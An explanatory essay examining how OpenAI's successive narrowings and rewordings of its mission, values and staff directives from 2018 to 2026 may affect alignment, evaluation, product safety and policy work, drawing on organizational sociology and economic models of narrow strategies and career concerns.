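# How narrowing an AI lab's stated mission affects its safety work

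## What a mission statement does, and what safety work at an AI lab includes

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, publish mission statements in charters, lists of company values and legal filings. Occasionally a lab rewrites its statement so that it covers less. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did this in its tax filings, as Ebrahim points out in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. The company's form for 2022 gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The form for 2024, which came out in November 2025, dropped "safely" and the wording about financial return, and gave the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as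 well as people can.)

The tax form doesn't show whether the lab's safety work lost ground too. The people who do that work need salaries, computing power and bosses who listen to them, and the form has no information about any of these. OpenAI also still mentions safety when it explains its mission on its website. Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, takes the deletion as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products, and he may be right.

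A mission is an organization's official statement of what it exists to do. A scope rule is more direct and tells staff which work is included and which is excluded. OpenAI's 2023 company value "AGI focus" is a scope rule because it made anything that didn't help with AGI "out of scope". Narrowing is a change to a mission or scope rule that removes a purpose, a qualifier or a class of work. OpenAI's deletion of "safely" from its mission counts as narrowing because it removed a qualifier, even though the same edit replaced "build" with the arguably wider "ensure".

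### Four kinds of safety work

"Safety work" at a lab covers four jobs, and the people who do them often have little in common.

- Alignment researchers try to make models pursue what their developers and users intend. One task is to train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it.
- Evaluators of dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Before a release they might test whether it can walk a novice through making a pathogen.
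- Product safety staff protect the people who use the product today. They decide, for example, how a chatbot should respond to a teenager who mentions suicide.
- Policy and societal researchers study the effects on everyone else, and advise governments. They might estimate which jobs a new model is likely to replace.

A narrower mission need not affect all four equally. Managers who want to concentrate on building AGI have an obvious reason to keep alignment researchers, since a model that doesn't follow instructions is a bad product. They have much less reason to pay labor economists, so safety work may lose ground on one team but not on another.

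Ground includes a team's status as well as its money and headcount. Status means the team's authority, reporting line, access and recognition. Evaluators who keep their salaries but lose their seat at the meeting where executives approve a release have lost something important that a budget would not show.

### What a mission does

In *Anchors Aweigh* (2019), the management scholars Grimes, Williams and Zhao describe a mission as a bridge between an organization's identity (the features its members regard as central and distinctive) and its actions. In their account, a mission influences members' attention and intentions. Members can't attend to everything, so they use the organization's values to filter which problems they notice, and they form plans that fit those values. Microsoft once stated this link at the end of its mission statement: "Everything we do reflects this mission and the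 values that make it possible."

Outsiders use missions differently, as a standard to hold the organization to. Ebrahim's concern about OpenAI's edit is that if neither the nonprofit foundation nor the company it partly owns has a mission that mentions safety, it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for safety.

Grimes and colleagues offer a theory illustrated with examples. Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) object in *Anchors Aweigh?* that it treats a mission as a single purpose, when almost every organization has several. They distinguish firms that pursue one mission, firms that give different missions to different units, and firms that try to blend their missions. An AI lab that wants models to be both capable and safe could take either of the last two approaches, by giving safety its own department or by making it part of everyone's job.

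The choice matters because, in the research that Varendh-Mansson and colleagues draw on, firms with separate units tend to play down or even drop goals that powerful audiences don't much value. Firms keep several goals when they have people who care about each one. On this view, a separate safety department is easy to cut, but its staff are also the people most likely to object.

### How one goal replaces another

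Long before AI labs existed, sociologists noticed goal displacement, in which another goal replaces an organization's official one. The new goal is often the organization's own survival or something it had been doing as a means to the official goal.

*Oligarchy* (Michels, 1966; first published in 1911) describes how this happened in Europe's socialist parties and trade unions. At first, members controlled their leaders closely. In one Italian farm workers' league, the leader needed four-fifths of the votes to win office and couldn't open wage talks without written authority signed by every member. As the work became more complicated, leaders needed to know law and public speaking. The German movement opened a school in Berlin to train its officials, and members gradually lost the ability to check what those officials did. Party members accepted this because they saw organization as the only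 route to socialism. They came to see "the revolutionary content of the party" in the organization itself, and preferred giving up internal democracy to weakening the organization.

AI labs can also swap means for end. If the end is to benefit humanity and AGI is the means, then managers who approve only work that helps with AGI are judging work by the means instead of the end. A good deal of the rest doesn't apply to labs, because nobody there elects the chief executive and so there is no democracy to lose.

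Merton (1957), in a 1940 essay included in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, explains how a swap like this can happen without anyone intending it. An organization needs reliable behavior, so it demands strict devotion to its rules. This discipline makes the organization efficient in general, but devoted staff come to treat the rules as absolute and stop weighing them against their purpose. They then deal badly and inefficiently with any case that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee.

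Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. He had spent part of that time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition, on a ship flying the American flag. The naturalization bureau decided that he had been out of the country and refused him citizenship.

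A lab manager who has absorbed the rule that only AGI counts could similarly turn down a study of how teenagers use the chatbot, even though whoever wrote the rule never had such a study in mind. But Merton also thought that officials follow rules rigidly because their careers reward it, through pensions, regular raises and promotion by seniority. AI labs offer less of that, and a researcher who dislikes a rule can often leave for a competitor. Merton's process would occur at a lab only if something else rewarded conformity.

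In his 1957 book *The Volunteers*, Columbia University researcher David Sills studied the March of Dimes, which Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio. Thousands of volunteers joined that fight, and it succeeded. *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, published in e-Volunteerism, raises the question of what happens to the volunteers' energy and devotion once the job is done.

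When the Salk vaccine proved effective in 1955, the foundation could have closed, but it took up a new goal. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a Different Mission*, it first broadened its mission and lost donations, volunteers and public support. It recovered after settling on birth defects.

This is about as benign as goal displacement gets, since the foundation changed course openly and for a cause few people would object to. It also gives some support to the view that focus is good for an organization. But although the foundation as a whole recovered, someone whose project fell outside birth defects may have seen the change less favorably, and a lab's safety team could end up in the same position.

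### Drifting, narrowing and catching up

Mission drift is a growing gap between what an organization does and its stated mission, and it can happen without any change to the mission's wording. Researchers have mostly studied it in social enterprises, which pursue a social purpose by selling things. Grimes and colleagues give the example of microfinance, where lenders who set out to serve the poor can drift by making larger loans, which go to wealthier clients.

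In *The governance of social enterprises*, Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014) divide these organizations into two types. A differentiated one makes money and pursues its social mission through separate activities, while an integrated one does both through a single activity. In either type, leaders are accountable for both financial and social performance, and to more than one group of stakeholders. They rely mainly on the governing board to set priorities among these demands and so prevent mission drift. OpenAI's structure makes it somewhat harder to rely on the board in this way. Ebrahim notes that after the October 2025 restructuring, all but one of the directors sat on both the nonprofit's board and the company's, and he finds it hard to see how they could oversee themselves.

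Scholars disagree about what counts as mission drift. Grimes and colleagues say it has occurred when audiences perceive a break between an organization's actions and its image. They add that drift can do good, as when a firm adapts to a changing world. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues reply that earlier work treated drift as slow and unintended, often recognized only in retrospect, and that deliberate strategic change is different. For judging safety work, the actual gap between a lab's actions and its image seems more useful than whether audiences perceive it, because a lab with good publicists could drift a long way before anyone noticed.

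People often run drift and narrowing together, and they can come apart in several ways.

A lab can narrow its stated mission without drifting from it. For example, it might delete a reference to safety while its managers still take the mission to include safety and the same people keep running the same tests. But if the lab deletes the reference and then closes its safety team, its actions still match its stated mission, so by definition it hasn't drifted, even though the safety work is gone. Anyone checking for a loss of safety work therefore has to compare the lab's conduct with both the old wording and the new.

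A lab can also drift from its stated mission without editing the statement. When the 2008 financial crisis came, Lehman Brothers had a mission statement about excellence and "unwavering" commitment to its customers and shareholders. Someone who only watches for edits will miss cases like this, which may well be more common than cases where the wording changes.

A lab may also change its conduct first and its mission statement later. Grimes and colleagues describe two technology companies that did this. Google spent years moving into robotics and biotechnology under a mission about organizing the world's information. Its co-founder Larry Page then suggested that the company had outgrown the mission, and it soon reorganized under the name Alphabet. Facebook adopted a new mission statement after public criticism of how it had handled users' data. Neither company was narrowing its mission, and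 Google was plainly widening its business.

Half of OpenAI's edit looks like this too. The company created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and promised Microsoft a share of future profits, up to 100 times its initial investment. Yet its tax form for 2022 still had the phrase about being unconstrained by a need for financial return. When OpenAI cut those words, it was describing an arrangement that was already several years old. It is much less obvious whether "safely" was also out of date, and nobody can settle that by reading mission statements.

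### Why it matters whether work seems to belong

If a mission statement's wording affects safety work, it most likely does so by shaping people's sense of what belongs at the lab, which academics call legitimacy. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) defines legitimacy as a general perception that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" within some shared system of norms and beliefs, and most later researchers use this definition. Here, the entity is a team, and the perception is that of its colleagues and bosses.

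Suchman distinguished three forms of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest, as when a product manager likes evaluations because they prevent scandals. Moral legitimacy rests on colleagues' belief that the work is right. Cognitive legitimacy is the least visible because people take the work for granted, and nobody thinks to ask why the lab has an evaluation team.

Twenty years later, Suchman and three co-authors refined the idea in *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), which sorts organizations into four states: accepted, proper, debated and illegitimate. People take an accepted organization for granted. A proper one has been examined and approved, and its position is a little less secure because people may examine it again. This suggests that a new scope rule could harm a team inside a lab well before anyone declares the team out of scope.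 If the rule moved the team from accepted to debated, the team's head would have to justify each request that used to go through without comment.

Deephouse and colleagues cite studies in which legitimacy raised the survival rates of nonprofits in Toronto and lowered the failure rate of American hospitals. Those studies are about whole organizations and how outsiders judge them. Legitimacy plausibly affects the survival of a team inside a company in the same way, but this is an extrapolation.

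### From wording to money, staff and status

The worry about narrowing a lab's mission is that the new wording will change managers' idea of what work belongs at the lab, and so change whom they hire, who gets computing power and who must sign off before a release. Over time, those decisions could leave safety teams with less money, fewer people or lower status.

Very few engineers read the tax forms in which their employer states its mission, and a mission that no manager consults can't change a decision. Some researchers expect a gap between official statements and daily practice to be normal, and call it decoupling. A scope rule that executives repeat at staff meetings is more likely to affect daily work than a phrase in a tax filing.

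Managers may also carry on as before despite the new wording, because they think safety is part of building AGI properly. Or they may try to change course and fail. Merton observed that officials take pride in their craft and resist changes that others impose on them. He mentions bureaucrats who withheld information from a new boss, or sent him so many documents that he couldn't sign them all, let alone read them. A determined safety team might delay a change in similar ways, at least for a while.

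A more serious problem is that the cause may lie outside the chain. In late 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company converted to a more traditional for-profit business. The mission changed during that conversion. If safety teams also lost resources in those years, investor pressure could explain both changes, in which case putting "safely" back into the mission would not help the teams.

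Finally, the money, staff and status given to safety work don't have to change together, or in the direction the mission's wording suggests. Ebrahim reports that under the October 2025 restructuring agreement, a safety and security committee of the foundation's board has powers that could include halting a product's release. The committee has a great deal of authority on paper, even though the company's mission no longer mentions safety.

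## Establishing what the new wording leaves out

Anyone who suspects that a lab has narrowed its mission should first collect dated versions of its official texts, then compare each version with the previous one line by line and classify the changes. They can then ask which of the four kinds of safety work has lost its warrant, meaning the official wording a team can cite when it asks for money or a hearing.

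OpenAI's past mission statements are fairly easy to collect. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page covers its tax filings for 2016 to 2024, and the Internet Archive has old copies of its careers page. Dating the wording is harder, because one document can involve several dates. A tax form covers one year, an officer may sign it late in the next, and OpenAI may have adopted the mission wording on it much earlier.

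OpenAI's narrowings fit four types, and one edit can belong to more than one of them.

- An exclusion clause puts some work outside the lab's business, as "out of scope" did. A manager can quote it when refusing a request, so it is the most direct narrowing a lab can put in writing.
- A deleted qualifier is a condition on the goal that has gone missing, such as "safely". Nothing becomes forbidden, but a team loses a word it could have cited.
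- Reordered priorities leave the work on the list and put something else ahead of it.
- With an order to staff, spoken or in a memo, an executive tells people what to drop, often without touching any published text. Outsiders usually learn of it from leaks and rarely have the exact words. The people who hear it do control the budgets, though.

### The Charter as a baseline

The oldest text worth comparing is OpenAI's Charter, a page of principles from 2018. In it, OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and committed itself to "the research required to make AGI safe", which firmly justified alignment research. The Charter also justified policy research, because OpenAI expected to publish less of its AI research over time but thought sharing work on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

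The other two kinds of safety work are harder to find in the Charter. OpenAI had no products in 2018, so it had no users to protect, although it did promise to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity. The closest it came to dangerous-capability evaluation was its worry that a race in the late stages of AGI development would leave no time for "adequate safety precautions". Because of that worry, OpenAI made the Charter's best-known promise, which was to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

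Under OpenAI's 2018 Charter, societal research already needed some connection to the mission. OpenAI expected AI to affect society widely before AGI arrived, but it promised to try to lead only in areas "directly aligned with our mission and expertise". It also argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy wouldn't be enough.

The Charter's web page has no date, but OpenAI was using the mission's wording by April 18, 2018, when Clark (2018) testified to Congress for the company. He listed public policy work among OpenAI's contributions so far and described two ways of pursuing the mission, direct technical work and analysis of AI's impacts, so studying those impacts was at least officially part of OpenAI's work.

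A year later, when OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary, it adopted a scope rule, saying it was "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It had around 100 employees in three main areas, one of which was safety. But according to a later post, OpenAI (2024), the company needed by 2020 to show investors that its technology could earn money before AGI, so it built a product, ending the exclusive focus after about a year. Scope rules can be short-lived, so the date one stopped applying matters as much as the date it started.

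### What "AGI focus" put out of scope

On September 25, 2023, OpenAI's careers page listed six core values: Audacious, Thoughtful, Unpretentious, Impact-driven, Collaborative and Growth-oriented. Matsakis (2023) reported in *OpenAI has quietly changed its 'core values'* that by October 12 OpenAI had replaced them with five others: AGI focus, Intense and scrappy, Scale, Make something people love, and Team spirit.

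The new wording still covers safety work. Its first sentence, quoted in The Independent's *ChatGPT creator quietly changes core values from ‘thoughtful’ to ‘scrappy’* (2023), commits OpenAI to building "safe, beneficial AGI" with a massive positive impact on humanity's future, and a project that makes AGI safe plainly helps with that. Matsakis quoted only the second sentence, "Anything that doesn't help with that is out of scope", which on its own does sound as if it rules out everything except building AGI.

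So alignment research formally stayed in scope. The change may even have strengthened its position, because none of the six old values had safety in its title. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could make nearly the same argument for their work, since it is hard to call a system safe without measuring what harm it could do.

It is less clear whether the new wording leaves out product safety. ChatGPT isn't AGI, so a manager could call protecting its users a distraction from building AGI. But product safety staff could cite the complete list in OpenAI's *Core values*, which includes a demand that products have "a transformatively positive effect on people's lives", under the heading "Make something people love". They could also cite the 2024 post where OpenAI wrote that it had learned from its first product how different safety in the real world is from what it had expected in the lab.

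Policy and societal research lost the most. Several old values have successors in the new list. "Unpretentious" became advice to "be unpretentious and do what works", and "Team spirit" covers much of what "Collaborative" did. "Thoughtful" has no successor. *Join us in shaping the future of technology*, OpenAI's careers page from March 2023, began its explanation of that value with "We thoroughly consider the consequences of our work". A researcher who wanted to study the effect of chatbots on jobs could have cited that sentence. From October on, the same researcher had to show that the study would help build safe, beneficial AGI.

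An undated OpenAI job listing, *Researcher, Trustworthy AI*, describes a team that studied how to get public input into a model's values and what happens when people treat AI as human. The listing justifies this research as a way to "shape A(G)I keeping societal impacts in mind", and asks for work that can inform actions or decisions. The brackets around the G let the team work on today's systems while still claiming to work on AGI.

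How hard this argument is to win depends on what the second "that" means in "anything that doesn't help with that". A good study of unemployment might easily qualify if it means a massive positive impact on humanity's future, but probably doesn't if it means building AGI, as the heading "AGI focus" suggests. The text allows both readings, so the decision falls to whoever approves the project. In the terms of the legitimacy research, societal work had moved from accepted to debated.

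Another of the new values, "Scale", may matter in borderline cases. OpenAI's advice under that heading was "When in doubt, scale it up." This excludes nothing, but it favors scaling when a decision is close, which will put evaluators at a disadvantage when they ask for a few more weeks before a larger training run.

A careers page is partly an advertisement for job applicants, and OpenAI didn't respond to Matsakis's request for comment, so it isn't clear how far managers used the list. By March 20, 2026, the page no longer listed "AGI focus" as a value. A copy from that date in Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Careers Page* gives the values as "Humanity first", "Act with humility", "Feel the AGI" and "Ship joy". It keeps "Intense focus" as an operating principle but omits the "out of scope" clause.

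### When "safely" came and went

The tax filings are better than the values for tracking changes, because there is one for every year. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces the mission's wording through the filings for 2016 to 2024, using version control software. In the filings for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans openly. The 2018 filing dropped the part about sharing plans openly. The 2020 filing shortened "humanity as a whole" to "humanity". The 2021 filing replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and changed OpenAI's aim from helping others develop and deploy safe AI to doing so itself.

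The word "safely" first appeared in OpenAI's mission statement in the filing for 2022. It stayed for 2023 and disappeared in the filing for 2024, along with nearly everything else in the statement. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, writes that every earlier filing included the word, which is wrong. But she is right on the more important point that the filing for 2024 was the first with no safety language in the mission. Every earlier version had included the phrase "safe AI technology", which the 2024 edit also removed.

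Gioino ties the deletion to the restructuring that OpenAI announced on October 28, 2025. The dates allow this but don't establish it. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* covers 2024, before the restructuring, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed it on November 17, 2025, twenty days after the announcement. It already uses the nonprofit's new name, OpenAI Foundation. The form alone doesn't show whether the board changed its mind about the mission in 2024, in 2025 or not at all.

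The narrowing may not have affected OpenAI's safety work at all, because the new wording was already in its 2018 Charter. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* pointed out, while the restructuring was still a proposal, that the nonprofit's articles of incorporation had the same sentence. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created a team to promote that mission in September 2024. IRS guidance asks nonprofits to report the mission in their mission statement, or one their governing body has otherwise adopted. If OpenAI's board regarded the Charter's sentence as the mission, the forms for 2018 to 2023 were the odd ones, and the 2024 form corrected them.

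OpenAI has explained the rewording, though not this instance of it. In the post of December 27, 2024, the company wrote that around 2019 it had "rephrased" its mission, and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity". Gioino presents this as a comment on the missing "safely", but OpenAI published it almost eleven months before Altman signed the form. (Clark's testimony suggests that 2019 is also slightly late for the new wording.)

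OpenAI says the rephrased mission came with a plan, mainly to try to build "safe AGI" and spread the benefits widely. The Charter likewise mentions building "safe and beneficial AGI" in the sentence after the mission. So OpenAI had moved safety from the goal to the plan, and the tax form includes only the goal.

Further down, the same form describes OpenAI's safety work in 2024, including grants for alignment and safety research, a new safety and security committee, and a method for teaching models the text of their safety rules. It also refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity", the phrase missing from the mission line. This makes it hard to believe that someone set out to remove safety from the nonprofit's work. The form reports that the nonprofit had one employee in 2024. OpenAI's researchers worked for the for-profit side.

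Deleting "safely" could do harm in the boardroom. The for-profit company is now a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's *Our structure* notes that such a corporation must advance its stated mission. Ebrahim adds that on safety and security questions, the company's board must consider only the mission and not the finances. That is a strong protection if the mission includes safety. Under the present wording, a director who wants to delay a release has to argue that the delay "benefits all of humanity", and a director who wants to go ahead can argue the same about the product. The argument for delay is often good, but it was shorter when the mission included the word "safely".

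Taylor's announcement of the restructuring, *Built to benefit everyone*, did list "building safe and aligned systems" among the aims of the foundation and the company. The tax-form edit therefore put none of the four kinds of safety work out of scope, though it removed one word that had applied to all of them.

### Code red and side quests

OpenAI's next two narrowings were orders to staff. On December 1, 2025, Altman sent a memo declaring a "code red" and calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The Associated Press (2025) reported that the memo postponed several other projects, namely ads, the Pulse personal assistant, and shopping and health agents. It listed no safety projects among the delays.

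The company presented this as temporary. At a conference on December 9, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap said, "It's a way of forcing company focus," and added, "We will come out of it" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to*).

Three months later, in the week of March 9, 2026, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff at a company-wide meeting to concentrate on coding tools and business customers. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. She also said the company was "very much acting as if it's a code red". Altman and the head of research, Mark Chen, were reviewing which areas to scale back.

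Simo's reported remarks don't define "side quest", and the accounts differ a little. The Information, which places the meeting in the week before the first reports of March 16, says she asked staff to refocus on business customers and cut down on distractions. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* describes the favored work as the "core business", which could include a good deal more than work for business customers. The wording doesn't show whether the order covered a particular team.

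The best guide to what the new wording leaves out is what OpenAI cut, which was products. It had already retreated from shopping inside ChatGPT, and in late March it canceled Sora, its video generator. Heath (2026), who was visiting the company's headquarters that day, describes "side bets" like Sora as making way for coding agents. The reported complaint behind the order was also about products. Current and former employees said OpenAI had launched too many at once and managers often moved computing power between teams at short notice.

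None of these accounts mentions safety work, and the order may have helped some of it. A company without a video app has fewer fake videos to deal with, so its product safety staff can spend more time on other problems. Alignment researchers also need computing power, so steadier allocation would help them. But the order also made business productivity the standard for judging work. Testing a coding agent for dangerous behavior does well by that standard because business customers care about it. A study of how lonely people use chatbots does badly, whereas in 2023 its defenders could at least have argued that it helped make AGI beneficial.

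The order also reversed the 2019 scope rule, which had treated commercial products as a distraction from research. Now anything that didn't serve paying businesses counted as a distraction. A sociologist studying goal displacement would examine this reversal before the tax form. Simo described the change as an ordinary phase, in which a company that has explored for a while concentrates on what works.

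### The principles of April 2026

Altman's *Our principles*, published on April 26, 2026, set out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Reporters who compared them with the Charter emphasized different changes. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, focused on what had been dropped, above all the focus on AGI and the promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) treated the document as a move into social and political questions. Both are right, so the change is not simply a narrowing.

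"AGI" appears twelve times in the Charter but only twice in the new principles, which are about twice as long. This helps policy and societal research. Altman wants "democratic processes" for key decisions about AI, suggests that governments may need new economic models, and wants to avoid "potential corrosive societal effects". A labor economist at OpenAI could cite any of these points without mentioning AGI. On June 3, OpenAI (2026) repeated the five principles in its public policy agenda and confirmed that they guide its policy work as well as its models.

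The new wording also covers the remaining kinds of safety work. Altman writes that OpenAI must "continue to do great work on technical alignment". His examples of new risks are a model that makes it easier to create a pathogen and models that are good at hacking, which are the risks that evaluators of dangerous capabilities test for. Product safety comes under "minimizing local harms". On paper, the new wording is broader than "AGI focus".

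Priorities have changed, though. "Long-term safety" was one of the Charter's four headings, and none of the five new headings includes safety. The closest is resilience, which comes fourth. List order by itself proves little, but Altman also writes that he can imagine future periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which implies that it isn't making much of that trade now. Users are to have "very broad latitude", and OpenAI will begin cautiously and relax constraints as evidence comes in. Altman calls the company's nervousness in 2019 about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, "a misplaced worry", and the same objection could be raised against an evaluator who recommends holding back the next model.

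It is also uncertain who will do the wider work. Under the principle of resilience, Altman expects OpenAI to solve new risks together with other companies, governments and society, and to make significant use of the foundation's resources. This could be sensible, since no lab can protect the world from a new pathogen alone. But it also means that OpenAI's principles can cover a subject while the people who study it work elsewhere, so the word "societal" in the text is not evidence that the company has a team for such work.

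The new principles omit the promise to assist a rival and don't mention the Charter at all. Altman doesn't withdraw the promise, so it is missing from the newer text but not repealed. The closest substitute is his expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding. This is weaker because it has no trigger and doesn't require anyone to stop competing. Altman does commit to being "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change".

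### How other labs word their missions

Other labs' missions help show how much a safety team can depend on a single word. Anthropic has described its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and Google DeepMind aims to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. "Responsibly" is a qualifier like "safely", and either company could delete it in the same way. Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 with the goal of understanding the true nature of the universe, and Mark Zuckerberg announced in 2025 that Meta would pursue personal superintelligence for everyone. Neither goal includes a safety qualifier, so a safety team at those companies has to use some other document to justify its work.

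How narrow a mission is matters less to a safety team than whether it covers the team's kind of work. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has the narrowest mission. It began with one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. That excludes far more than "AGI focus" did, but it gives alignment researchers a very strong justification for their work, because their subject is half of the goal. Product safety staff would have nothing to do there until a product exists, and policy researchers would have to argue that their work belongs.

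The table applies the same test to OpenAI's changes since 2023.

| Change | Date | Type | Safety work left in | Safety work left out or in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI focus" and four other values replace six older ones | Between September 25 and October 12, 2023 | Exclusion clause | Alignment research and dangerous-capability evaluation | Policy and societal research becomes arguable; product safety relies on other values |
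| "Safely" and "safe AI technology" leave the mission on the tax form | Form for 2024, signed November 17, 2025 | Deleted qualifier | All four kinds, under "benefits all of humanity" | None excluded, but all four lose words they could cite |
| "Code red" memo | December 1, 2025 | Order to staff, described as temporary | No safety work on the reported list of delays | Unclear |
| Order against "side quests" | Week of March 9, 2026 | Order to staff | Work that business customers value, such as testing coding agents | No safety work named; societal research and some consumer safety have a weaker claim |
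| Careers page no longer has the "out of scope" clause | By March 20, 2026 | Widening | All four kinds | None |
| Five principles | April 26, 2026 | Reordered priorities, with some widening | All four kinds, with more room for policy and societal research | The promise to assist a safer rival is absent; some societal work may go to outside bodies |

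## How a narrower scope reaches budgets, hiring and careers

OpenAI's "AGI focus" value put societal research in doubt, but the wording could only hurt those researchers if a manager refused them something because of it, or if they stopped asking for things. Economists and political scientists have described several ways this could happen. Most of them had ordinary companies or government agencies in mind, so their theories apply only loosely to an AI lab. Several of the theories also imply that a narrow mission helps whatever work it names, which could benefit safety work, since "AGI focus" named safe AGI.

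### Why a company might turn down profitable work

Until the late 1960s, A&P was the largest grocery chain in the United States. When customers' tastes changed and competitors began to make money from other goods, A&P stuck to food. A divisional president conceded that non-food items had higher margins, but said "it's just not our business". Rotemberg and Saloner (1990), in *Benefits of Narrow Business Strategies*, argue that a sensible company might refuse an opportunity like this because the refusal can motivate the people who do its main work.

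In their model, an employee can search for a better way to do her job. The search takes effort worth *d* to her and succeeds with probability *P*. The company can't pay her for the effort, because no outsider could check how hard she tried. But it can promise a bonus *k* for any idea it adopts, since her co-workers will notice if it breaks the promise. She searches if her expected bonus, *P* × *k*, is at least *d*. A company with a single line of business adopts any idea she finds that is worth more than the bonus.

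Suppose the company then opens a second line of business, with its own employee who also looks for ideas. Managers will sometimes adopt his idea instead of hers, either because both ideas do the same job, such as improving how the company manages inventory, or because the company has enough money for only one. If they choose his idea in a fraction *q* of the cases where she succeeds, her expected bonus falls to *P* × (1 − *q*) × *k*.

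In an invented example, the employee has a 50% chance of finding an idea, searching takes effort she values at $4,500, and the bonus is $10,000. In the narrow company she expects to earn $5,000 from searching, so she searches. In the broad company, managers prefer the other employee's idea in a quarter of the cases where she finds one. That lowers her expected bonus to $3,750, which is less than the value of her effort, so she stops searching.

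The managers who pass her over may be acting sensibly. Say her idea is worth $11,000 to the company but carries a $10,000 bonus, while his is worth $4,000 and carries an $800 bonus. The company keeps $1,000 from her idea and $3,200 from his, so it adopts the worse idea. A bigger bonus doesn't solve the problem. It would have to be at least $12,000 to make up for the times she loses, and the company would never pay that much for an $11,000 idea, though a bigger bonus would work if her idea were worth more than $12,000. Letting the company bargain with her afterwards and use her idea for a token payment doesn't help either, because she will see that coming too.

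The company earns more by closing the second line of business, even though that line is profitable. It can then offer her a bonus of just over $9,000, the least that keeps her searching, and make almost $1,000 from her on average, which is more than the $800 the other employee was bringing in.

Researchers at an AI lab are more likely to be rewarded with computing power, or the satisfaction of seeing the lab use their method in its next model, than with a bonus. But the same logic applies fairly well. An alignment researcher who spends a year on a new training method risks managers choosing a cheap filter from the product safety team that blocks the same bad outputs. If the lab commits itself only to safe AGI, she has fewer competitors and more reason to start. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities benefit in the same way if managers count their tests as part of making AGI safe. A labor economist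 at the same lab, like the employee whose line of business closed, can expect no reward because no manager will adopt her findings.

In the model, narrowing helps a company only if the work it keeps is expected to be worth more than the work it drops. Rotemberg and Saloner find no benefit from closing one of two equally promising teams that are racing each other. Narrowing also doesn't help companies that don't innovate. Indian Head Mills, a textile company that bought nearly bankrupt competitors and kept only their profitable parts, did well with a broad range of products. The version of the model in which the company can afford only one idea doesn't apply to a company that can borrow enough for both. It probably still applies to AI labs, because although they raise a great deal of money, they are often short of computing power.

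Employees also have to believe that the company will stay narrow. Rotemberg and Saloner mention that Intel tried hard to suppress its own work on RISC processors, a simpler type of chip, then entered that business once the chips had proved viable. OpenAI's 2019 promise to develop technology and not products lasted about a year. An alignment researcher who remembers that has some reason to doubt the next scope rule, so she may gain less from it than the model implies. The labor economist's loss depends less on trust, since a manager can turn her down today even if the rule changes next year.

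### Getting credit for the work

Most people in government can't earn large bonuses, and they work hard partly because a good reputation will get them a better job. Economists call this motive career concerns. In *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993), Tirole uses it to explain why a mission can change what people do even when nobody's pay depends on it.

In Tirole's simplest model, an official's result on a task is *x* = *θ* × *e*, where *θ* is talent and *e* is effort. Future employers see the result and try to infer her talent. If they assume she ignored the task, they learn nothing about her talent from the result and don't reward it, so she has no career incentive to try. If they assume she tried, they treat a good result as evidence of talent, so trying helps her career. Either situation can persist indefinitely. Tirole compares this to students who could study mathematics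 or Latin. Even if the two subjects are equally hard and equally good for society, students will neglect Latin if universities select on math grades.

A mission can determine which task people choose to work on, because staff and their future employers both know which one the organization cares about. On this view, "AGI focus" could hurt societal researchers even if no manager refused them anything, simply because everyone at the lab assumed that the ambitious people were working on something else.

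The same theory gives economists their main argument for narrow missions. *The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) finds that officials have weaker incentives when their agency pursues several missions, and weaker still when outsiders can't tell which mission an official is pursuing. Tirole's earlier paper explains that when staff are split between two goals and observers don't know who is working on which, they can't give anyone full credit for a success or full blame for a failure, so staff have less reason to try hard.

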